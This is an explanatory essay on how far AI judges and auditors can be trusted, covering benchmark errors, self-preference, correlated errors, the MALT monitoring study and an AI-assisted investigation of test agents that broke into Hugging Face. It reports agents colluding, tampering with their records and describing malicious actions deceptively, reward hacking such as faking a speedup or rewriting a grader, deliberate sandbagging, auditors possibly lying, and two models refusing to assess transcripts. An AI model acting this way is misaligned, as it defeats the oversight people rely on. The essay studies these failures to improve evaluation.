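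An AI judge that disagrees with those ratings may be wrong, or the rater may have given an opinion they would not have held a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues don't think all preferences are this unstable. People probably do have a stable view when one answer is clearly better. Their views are less stable on questions of harm, political neutrality or tone, where raters may also understand the criterion differently. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Asking the same person twice will not reveal this difference, because each may apply their own meaning consistently.

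Experts disagree as well. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on decisions that European executives face, calls human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks but accepts that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. On six sets of texts, Rao and Callison-Burch measured how closely each human rater matched the average of the others, using a form of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Four AI judges matched the human average better than individual people did on four of the sets, and about equally well on a fifth. On the sixth, essays by language learners, the judges scored 0.18 and the people 0.50. The comparison slightly favours the judges, because the average they had to match included one more rating. Even so, people who rated chat dialogues agreed so little with one another that a judge could easily do better. On all seven sets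 that the judges marked on a graded scale, they agreed with one another more than with people, which could mean that they share mistakes.

Answers to factual questions are right or wrong whatever people prefer, but people write the reference answers, which can also be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take an expert about a day or less to solve. They reworded each problem to have a numerical answer that a program could compare with the specialist's, because using an AI judge would introduce another source of error.

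OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. The researchers first thought it had got several more wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Each time, the corrected solution agreed with the model. The researchers found these errors because the model's answer differed from the reference. If a model and a specialist had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check again.

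Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined answers that had been marked wrong on six widely used physics tests. In the three tests drawn from public exercises and exams, they reviewed 152 such answers and found the model at fault in only four. In the other 148, the question was flawed, the reference answer was wrong or the grader had rejected a correct answer. One question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6) and the reference answer was (√6/18)*P*. These are equal, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and gave the model zero.

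An AI judge would probably have caught that mistake. On the one public test whose grader could use a language model, physicists attributed only 3 of 22 reviewed cases to the grader and 18 to the questions or reference answers. An AI judge is therefore useful for deciding whether two answers say the same thing. But if it only compares an answer with a wrong reference, it will repeat the reference's error.

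On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections, while the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. These scores amount to about 95 and 91 correct answers on average, so almost all of the rise comes from dropping questions. For this test and the three public ones, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the model had failed every attempt, so they could find good answers marked wrong but not bad answers marked right. Ansari and colleagues show convincingly that many of the apparent failures weren't the model's fault, but their estimate of how good the model is remains less certain.

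These cases also show that outcome assessment still needs one kind of explanation. When a model's answer differs from the reference answer, someone has to work through the physics to find out which one is wrong. As long as someone can still follow the subject, they can settle the question with an explanation of why an answer is correct, without knowing how the model arrived at it.

### How many human labels a judge can save

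When human labels are necessary but expensive, the natural compromise is to collect a few and let an AI judge grade the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, it can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

They first show why the judge's marks are not enough by themselves. If a judge agrees with the experts on 85% of a model's answers, its estimate of the model's success rate can be wrong by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. The error may differ between models, so without further information, the judge can only be trusted to rank two models correctly if they are more than 30 points apart. It may even rank models backwards. This can happen on yes-or-no questions when several models get right everything the judge gets right, and more. The judge marks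 each extra correct answer wrong because it differs from its own, so the best model gets the lowest score.

High agreement isn't always necessary either. In one of their simulations, a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random ranked ten models almost perfectly. Mistakes that fall equally on every model largely cancel out when the models are compared.

A few human labels can correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge passes 80% of a very large set of answers. Experts mark a random sample of them, and on that sample the judge's pass rate is 5 points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is 75%. The experts are now measuring the judge's error instead of the model's success rate, which takes fewer labels if the judge's marks follow theirs closely. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weighting of the two sources, the labels are worth

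1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

times as many as before, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels worth about 133. To make them worth 200, *ρ*² has to reach one half.

The highest value this correlation can reach sets the limit. If a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, 100 of its answers are wrong. A judge that is no more accurate than the model must also make at least 100 mistakes when grading those answers. The judge is most useful if it catches all 100 wrong answers and its only mistakes are flagging 100 good ones. It then passes 800 answers, all of them good, and flags 200, half of which are wrong.

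The judge leaves no uncertainty about the 800 answers, but each of the 200 it flagged is as likely to be right as wrong. Statisticians measure uncertainty by variance, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for something that happens with probability *p*. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a fifth of the answers and zero for the rest, which averages 0.05. This reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8, so about 556 labels give the same precision as 1,000 without the judge.

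The same calculation works for other success rates. If the model is right with probability *b*, the judge flags a share 2(1 − *b*) of the answers, and the remaining variance is a quarter of that, or (1 − *b*)/2. Dividing the original variance, *b*(1 − *b*), by the remaining variance gives 2*b*, which is always less than 2 because no model in this setting is perfect. The full proof covers every other way in which the judge's mistakes could fall and shows that the ratio never exceeds 2.

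The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each answer is simply right or wrong, and the judge gives a simple pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for the standard correction method.
- The experts mark a random sample of the answers.
- The estimate must be correct on average, and nobody knows the judge's error rates beforehand.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. This describes a judge weaker than the model when judging an answer is about as hard as giving one.

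In experiments with real models, the saving was usually smaller than the theorem's maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, it exceeded a factor of 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. A weak model can also be a good judge of a strong one on tasks that are much easier to check than to do. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the rates at which a judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails answers into the estimate. Reliable limits on those rates could save more labels, but somebody has to establish them, and they may change with each new model. The saving is therefore likely to be smallest for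 a newly released model that outperforms every available judge, which is when developers would most like to avoid paying experts.

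## Judges that resemble what they judge

An AI judge's random mistakes largely cancel out when it ranks models. Mistakes it shares with a system it is judging do more harm, because the judge then passes errors it should have caught. The two may share mistakes because they are the same model, because one company trained both, or because both received nearly the same prompt.

### Search systems graded by their own components

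The clearest case of a shared prompt comes from search. TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, has compared search systems for decades. Each system returns a ranked list of passages for each query, human assessors grade the passages for relevance, and a formula turns the grades into a score. One common formula, NDCG, gives a score from 0 to 1, which is highest when the most relevant passages come first.

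In 2024 one part of TREC also used an AI judge called UMBRELA, which gives GPT-4o a query and a passage and asks for a relevance grade. Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) ranked the submitted systems by the human grades and by UMBRELA's, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The value was 0.89, so the two rankings disagreed on the order of roughly one pair of systems in 18. They concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual grading and that adding people to the process brought no obvious benefit.

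In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) objected that weak systems, which any judge can recognise, push this figure up. Among the 20 best systems, τ was only 0.51, so the rankings ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs differently. This is weaker evidence against AI judges than it seems, because people had graded only 27 of the 301 queries, and a second group of human assessors would probably also disagree with the first about systems that score nearly the same. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge this noise but don't measure it.

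Their more basic objection is that judging and searching have become the same task. Many search systems finish with a re-ranker, a model that estimates how relevant each passage is and sorts them accordingly. An AI judge makes the same estimate to grade the result. Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, writes in *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* that the judging prompt usually mirrors the prompt that produced the output, that this makes the judge ineffective, and that a better rubric won't fix it. Developers can easily miss the problem because the resulting scores are high.

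Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every system used the judge in this way. They re-sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new lists with both the human grades and UMBRELA's. By the human grades, the re-sorted lists were consistently better than the originals, so using the judge as a component did improve the search results. But twelve of the re-sorted systems scored more than 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human grades.

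The two rankings also diverged. Across the 60 best systems, τ fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, and seven of the ten pairs among the top five were ordered differently. The inflated scores are the more convincing result, because five systems are too few to show much. Among the top 20, τ fell only from 0.51 to 0.44, so most of that disagreement existed before the re-sorting.

The simulation is an extreme case because the systems used the judge's exact grades. Two real entries from Clarke's team resembled the judge more loosely. The team designed one to exploit the AI judge, using GPT-4o with a different prompt to grade and compare passages. It came 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under the human grades. The other used a language model to re-sort a standard list of results. It rose from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA and from 9th to 4th under the human grades, so the AI judge was about right in this case.

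*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea from the other direction by using eight re-rankers as judges. They did at least as well as UMBRELA in 40% to 50% of comparisons, which supports the view that re-ranking and judging relevance are the same task. Each re-ranker rated its own search results highest, followed by those of related re-rankers and then the rest. Its preference for its own results is almost guaranteed, because if a re-ranker sorts passages by score and counts those above a certain score as relevant, its own list will always put the "relevant" ones first.

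### Knowing the prompt and knowing the answers

A later experiment, *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between a system that has the judge's prompt and one that also has its answer key. It studied systems that respond to a request with a cited report, for example on the lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup. For each of 19 requests, human assessors read the source documents and wrote 10 to 20 questions, with answers, that a good report should cover. An AI judge checked each sentence of a report against this list and whether the cited source supported the sentence.

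The researchers' system, Crucible, generates a list of questions and writes a report to answer them. In one version, Crucible ran the judge's citation check on its draft and deleted the sentences that failed, which raised its citation score by 18% to 20%. Filtering for relevance in the same way raised the share of relevant sentences by 3% to 7%, but the report then usually covered fewer of the assessors' questions. When the researchers gave Crucible those questions, it covered 44% to 59% more of them. With both the questions and the judge's prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

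Dietz and colleagues describe the prompt's effect as a weak signal, so the experiment doesn't show that a mirrored prompt alone makes a judge ineffective. It suggests that a list of facts written by people protects the judge until a system can guess the list. Guessing is a realistic threat because developers increasingly ask language models to draft such lists, and another language model may well produce the same items.

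Results from TREC in 2025 suggest that the prompt matters more. In one part, an AI judge used the same citation check that Crucible had used to filter its drafts. Filtering raised Crucible's citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored at least 0.97. In another part, people checked the citations, and scores for different versions ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. These were separate evaluations, so the comparison is rough, but the AI judge seems to have stopped distinguishing between methods that people could tell apart.

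### The case for AI relevance judges

Upadhyay and colleagues published before this critique, and later defences of AI relevance judges are narrower. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites studies in which language models graded passages about as well as TREC's assessors and better than crowd workers, but it leaves open whether the models can detect small differences between the best systems. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports that replacing human grades with model grades usually changes rankings little, with τ at 0.8 or higher, but it also warns about comparisons between the best systems.

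*NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found AI grades adequate for comparing systems on measures that depend on how high the relevant documents appear, such as NDCG, but not on measures that only count the relevant documents in the top ten. The study also argues that, because human annotators differ from one another, a project that can afford only one may get a stable baseline from an AI judge instead.

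*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges consistently overrated passages that didn't meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence. Overrating every system equally wouldn't change the ranking, but the grades were also sensitive to a passage's length and wording, so a system that returns longer passages could rank higher than it should.

Much of the dispute is about which systems the judges will assess. Defenders tested AI judges mainly on systems that didn't contain one, whereas the critics' simulation put one in every system. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, accepts that AI judges make good components. She argues that developers therefore build a successfully tested judge into their next systems, and the test soon goes out of date because these systems no longer resemble the ones it used. Developers can also copy common safeguards, such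 as varying the prompt or combining several judges. She would keep AI judges but collect fresh human judgements on current systems in every round of evaluation.

Those human judgements are an *outside check*, a test of an assessor that does not depend on that assessor or on systems like it. They don't require anyone to explain how a search system works, so this criticism doesn't defeat the weak form of the argument for doing without explanations. It is more serious for the strong form, which relies on AI judges where people can't check the outputs themselves.

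### Medical answers and same-provider judges

A judge can also resemble a judged system because both come from the same company. Researchers call it *self-preference* when a judge scores its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. Zheng and colleagues raised the problem in 2023, and Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models could recognise their own writing and favoured it. The bias is hard to measure because a model that gives itself high marks may be biased, may be lenient towards every model, or may deserve them.

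*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) tried to separate these possibilities. Afrasyab, a physician at a Swedish company, took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe answer would acknowledge that something was missing, ask about it or express suitable uncertainty. Four models each answered all 50 conversations, then each judged all 200 answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge considered appropriate, with models' verdicts on their own answers in bold.

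| Answers from | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | **86** | 78 | 67 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | **94** | 90 | 92 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84 | 78 | **74** | 74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 72 | 56 | **72** |

GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average, a gap of 16 points. But GPT-5.5 was about 5 points more lenient than those judges on other models' answers. Subtracting this leniency leaves a preference of about 11 points for answers from its own provider.

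For Grok 4.3, the correction works in the opposite direction. Grok approved fewer of its own answers than the other judges did, but it was even stricter with other models' answers, so relative to its usual standard it favoured itself by about 4 points. The corrected figure was 11 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and −2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Afrasyab tested whether this pattern could be chance by trying all 24 ways of matching the four judges to the four models, as if each matched pair shared a provider. The real matching gave the strongest effect, so the *p*-value is 1/24, or about 0.04, the smallest this test can produce. The effect for GPT-5.5 alone wasn't statistically significant. The study also used only one model from each company, as both judge and judged system, so it can't show whether a judge would favour a different model from the same company.

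Even so, the choice of judge changed the results. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own answers as overconfident, which ranked it second best of the four models. The other three judges rated 30% of its answers as overconfident, which ranked it third. Removing any one judge from the full panel of four left the order unchanged, so using a mixed panel largely solved this problem.

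A mixed panel did not correct the judges' general leniency. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab graded 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. The clinicians found 52% and 70% of the answers appropriate, while the four AI judges found between 66% and 84% appropriate. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician.

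The size of this gap is uncertain because the clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.47). The deletions were also crude. Of the 33 shortened conversations behind these 50 answers, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered without the deleted text. But these flaws probably don't explain the leniency. When Afrasyab kept only the clinical questions that lacked necessary information, the gap between the judges and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 points.

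### Preference for a model family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether judges favour related models even when they never grade their own answers. It used models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. An answer earned 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie. If a judge reversed its preference when the order was swapped, the result counted as a tie.

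An obvious way to measure bias is to compare the points a judge gives its own family with the points it gives the others. By this measure, Qwen seemed heavily biased, giving its own family an average of 0.62 and the others 0.46. Yi seemed unbiased, at about 0.50 for both. But Qwen's answers were the best in the study and Yi's the worst, so the measure mixed bias with quality. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and compared the judges:

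| Answers from | Average points from same-family judge | Average points from other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 |

Each of the four model families scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher with its own judge. Yi's judge was about as biased as Qwen's, but Yi's weak answers had hidden this. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on a subset of the answers, so differences in answer quality probably don't explain it.

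Familiarity may be part of the explanation. On average, the judges assigned each piece of same-family text about twice the probability they assigned to text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%, although the researchers warn that this doesn't prove familiarity caused the effect. The judges were also older open models with a strong position bias, reversing 55% of their verdicts when the order changed, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models.

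Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid such problems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that judges favour models that function like them, and that models' mistakes grow more alike as capability rises. If that trend continues, truly independent judges will be hardest to find for the most capable models.

### The arithmetic of correlated errors

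*Correlated errors* are mistakes that two systems make on the same items more often than independent systems would. Suppose two systems each err on a proportion *p* of items and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The proportion on which both err is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the variance of a single system's errors, *p*(1 − *p*). If each system errs on 10% of items and their errors are independent, both err on 1% of items. With a correlation of 0.6, the overlap rises to 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%.

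Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions, and an AI judge answers the same questions and approves the answers that match its own. Each is wrong on 10% of the questions.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passes | 82% | 92.8% |
| Wrong answers among those passed | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Chance that the judge passes a wrong answer | 10% | 64% |

The correlated judge agrees with the system more often, but its approval is much weaker evidence that the system works well. Someone who saw only the pass rates might conclude that the system had improved. Dietz warns of the same effect, in which high scores hide a failure.

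Adding more judges helps less than people might expect. The correlation between pairs of judges isn't enough to calculate how often a majority will be wrong, so the calculation needs a further assumption. In a simple model, all the judges give the same verdict on 60% of items, as if they were a single judge, and judge the other 40% independently. The errors of any two judges then have a correlation of 0.6.

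| Number of judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 6.3% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 6.0% |

However many judges join the panel, its error rate can't fall below 6%, because on most items it has only one opinion.

Afrasyab's medical judges show a similar pattern. The stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 answers, and the four judges passed 17, 16, 12 and 9 of those. If the judges had done so independently, all four would have passed about two of the same rejected answers, but they passed eight. For the answers rejected by the more lenient clinician, the expected number is about one and the actual number was five. Agreement among all four judges was therefore much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would have been.

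Afrasyab also tried combining the verdicts in different ways. A rule that passed any answer approved by at least two judges let through 16 of the 24 answers the stricter clinician rejected, almost as many as GPT-5.5 did alone. Requiring all four judges to approve let through eight, only one fewer than Grok 4.3 alone. There were too few answers to establish which rule is best.

A larger study also found little benefit from voting. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared the verdicts of five AI judges with human votes on about 4,000 contests between nine systems. The best two judges each ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the human ranking. The next two each differed on 6 pairs and the worst on 15. A majority vote of all five differed on 4, worse than the best two judges but better than the other three. Correlated errors could explain this, but so could a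 few poor judges outvoting the good ones. A panel may still be sensible for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best.

### Testing whether an audit repeats the auditor's preferences

A favourable audit is worth little if the auditor is inclined to approve what a related system does. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, faced this problem at Reddit. An AI auditor received a post, the rules that applied to it and another model's decision to approve or remove it. The auditor had to cite a rule and then say whether the rules could support the decision. It found 92.3% of decisions defensible in a representative sample, even though the moderating model often disagreed with human moderators. Where that model had approved posts that human moderators had removed, the auditor considered about 80% of the approvals defensible.

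O'Herlihy and Català conclude that agreement with moderators is a poor measure when rules allow more than one reasonable decision. But an auditor that tended to justify any AI decision would have produced the same numbers. They offer four checks against this possibility.

O'Herlihy and Català point to the gap between the auditor's verdicts and the moderators' decisions. They argue that an auditor that simply preferred the model's outputs would have found few of them defensible. This seems backwards, since such an auditor would approve most of them. The gap shows that the auditor and the moderators apply different standards, but it is no reason to trust the auditor's.

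Human ratings provide a better check, and the only one of the four that uses evidence from outside the auditor. For 30 cases, 121 people rated how defensible each decision was, and their ratings correlated at 0.66 with the auditor's. However, 30 cases is a small sample, and by a rough calculation the true correlation could be between about 0.4 and 0.8. An auditor could also rank the cases roughly correctly while being too lenient about all of them, as the medical judges seem to have been.

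O'Herlihy and Català also audited the same 37,286 decisions from one Reddit community three times, first using only the rule titles, then with short descriptions, and finally with the full text. The proportion of cases in which the auditor thought the rules could also support the opposite decision fell from 18.2% to 8.8% and then 7.4%. An auditor that ignored the rules would not have changed its answers this way. But the proportion of decisions it found defensible barely moved, from 97.4% to 98.1%, so the check provides much stronger evidence about its judgements of ambiguity than about its approvals. A stronger test would be to reverse a rule and see whether the auditor then rejected the decisions it had approved.

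In the remaining check, cases the auditor called ambiguous also had less stable scores. This check is weak because both signals come from the same auditor, and the stability score is calculated partly from its answer to the question about ambiguity. The check shows that the auditor is consistent with itself, but a biased auditor can be consistent too.

The paper contains another useful test besides the four. The researchers reversed 123 of the moderation model's decisions, and their safeguards detected 115 of the reversals. An auditor that justified every decision would have failed this test, but one that shared the moderation model's preferences could have passed, because a reversed decision goes against those preferences. Ruling that out would require the auditor to catch mistakes the moderation model actually made, which people would first have to identify without the auditor's help.

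## An investigation of AI agents carried out by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI later let in three outside researchers. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

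Everybody already knew the outcome, so the investigators' job was to explain it. The Etzionis had proposed that an AI "interrogator" do this kind of work, and here AI did most of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how their tasks would be scored, which nobody could have learned from the break-in alone. It also explains in unusual detail why its findings might be wrong.

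### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its *written reasoning*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The investigators also had a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

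Suppose the average transcript was two million tokens long, or about 1.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all. Even a random sample of 30 would take 3,000 hours. Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, and this rough calculation supports them.

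They therefore delegated most of the analysis to *auditing agents*, AI agents that plan and run their own investigation of another model. These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent managing several layers of others. OpenAI provided the model for free, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth, at up to 400 million tokens a minute by the end. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others had run on an internal research model.

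Much of the work consisted of sweeps, in which the investigators chose a type of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans, and GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for it, section by section. For each section, it listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An auditing agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions.

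The investigators turned to AI because there was too much for them to read. They ran twelve sweeps over the full set, and the auditing agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. This was also too much to read, and the investigators say they didn't have time to read and use much of the output from three of the sweeps.

### Errors, sympathy and possible lies

The auditing agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. A sweep for another behaviour missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. They expect there are more errors they haven't caught. Better instructions helped somewhat, but the investigators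 believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the perspective of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had described a malicious action in false, harmless-sounding terms, and the auditing agent's account did not make the deception clear. A second auditing agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board the attackers were using to coordinate.

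The investigators worry that such accounts made the agents seem more honest than they were, and perhaps more impressive and better coordinated. Self-preference may have contributed, since the same model sometimes both investigated and was investigated. The second opinion did not guard against this, because it came from an assessor with the same weakness.

Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. During the attack it had cooperated extensively with other agents on activity it knew to be unwanted, and the researchers suspected that reading about this might make it more likely to collude again. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught any. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis and "semi-jokingly" called the project a "slop-vestigation", wrote that the auditing agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying.

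An overly sympathetic account and a deliberately misleading one can look the same to someone who reads only the account. Comparing the account with the transcript can expose both.

### What people could check

The investigators did this where they could. They read many of the messages and excerpts from many transcripts, though an auditing agent had usually chosen the excerpts. They also read some passages picked at random and others that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out. The work was slow because a single passage was hard to interpret without a lot of context.

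This kind of check works better when an auditing agent reports that an attacker did something than when it reports that no attacker did, because only in the first case can it point to a passage in the transcript for a person to read. For example, the investigators found no agent that went through with warning a human. The strength of that finding depends on how likely the sweep was to notice a warning, which nobody had measured. The investigators accept that their sweeps could also have missed stronger attempts to deceive people, especially if there were only a few.

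The investigators did manage two more systematic checks, both on the timing of the agents' actions. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators, with help from auditing agents, built a method for estimating the times. As a small outside check, they asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The estimates were accurate to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time while working, and to within a few minutes for the other ten, which the method had to estimate from nearby actions. In a larger test, the investigators hid times already in the transcripts and used the method to recover them. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

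The other check tested whether the transcripts were complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an auditing agent search the transcripts for where an agent had written each one. On the second visit they had only about 285 transcripts, and the search found the author of just three of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, estimated that these transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity, and supplied a much fuller set.

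With the final set, the auditing agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. That is slightly optimistic, since one failure in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a true figure of about 95%. Still, this was a good task to give to an AI, because a person can easily confirm a match, and a failed search leads to the safer mistake of making the records look less complete than they are.

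Both checks assume that the records are sound, but some agents had tampered with parts of theirs. The investigators found small cases of this and couldn't rule out others. In the model that the economists Gans and Holden (2026) present in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, even rare audits can deter an AI agent from misconduct if the agent can't predict them and the evidence survives its attempts to conceal it. If the agent can erase the evidence, the audits are no longer enough.

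### Transcripts with known answers

Nobody can calculate how often the auditing agents were wrong, because nobody has a complete list of what the Hugging Face agents did. Calculating an error rate requires transcripts that people have already labelled. METR (2025) published such a collection, MALT, nine months before the attack. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them.

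METR used it to test AI judges. A judge reads a transcript in pieces and scores it from 0 to 10 for signs of misbehaviour, and the researchers flag every transcript that scores above some cut-off. The *detection rate* is the share of bad transcripts they flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good transcripts they flag. Lowering the cut-off raises both. METR chose a false-alarm rate of 5% because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. At that rate, the best judges caught 87% of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by breaking the rules of its task, and 78% of sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms.

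The judge missed some obvious cases. One agent had to make a program run faster, but instead changed the clock so that the program would seem a thousand times faster. It labelled the change a "performance trick" in its code. The judge gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

The detection rates are also less certain than they look. MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so sampling error alone means the 87% could be about 80% to 93%. METR found these examples by looking for odd scores and telltale words, with some help from AI classifiers, so the collection probably lacks the cases that are hardest to spot. Most of the sandbagging examples are artificial. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove references to the instruction from Claude's written reasoning. Real sandbagging could be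 much subtler, and METR warns against relying on this method to catch it.

The Hugging Face investigation prompted two political scientists, Andy Hall and Dan Thompson, to repeat METR's tests with newer models (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026). They kept GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from the original study and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They left METR's prompt almost unchanged so that the results would be comparable, and included a second dataset of risky actions that agents had taken for real users. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to assess the transcripts.

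At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every judge flagged a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that graded its work so that the work always passed. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, gives a 98% detection rate for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

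GPT-5 was also the best judge in METR's tests, where the top detection rate for reward hacking was 87%. The two studies' rates probably differ because METR published only about two thirds of its transcripts, so the studies would have tested GPT-5 on different cases. If so, the same judge's detection rate can vary by about ten points depending on the cases.

### When one transcript in a hundred is bad

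A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but it causes trouble when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, 1% of them bad, and a judge with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad transcripts** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| **Good transcripts** | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| **Total** | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

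Only 800 of the 5,750 flags, or about 14%, are correct. If a person needs half an hour to review each flag, the company pays for 2,875 hours of work, most of it spent on agents that did nothing wrong. Another 200 bad transcripts are not flagged at all.

OpenTools reports that Hall and Thompson's study found a less lopsided ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, which means 40% of flags were correct. The error rates in this example would produce that ratio if 4% of transcripts were bad.

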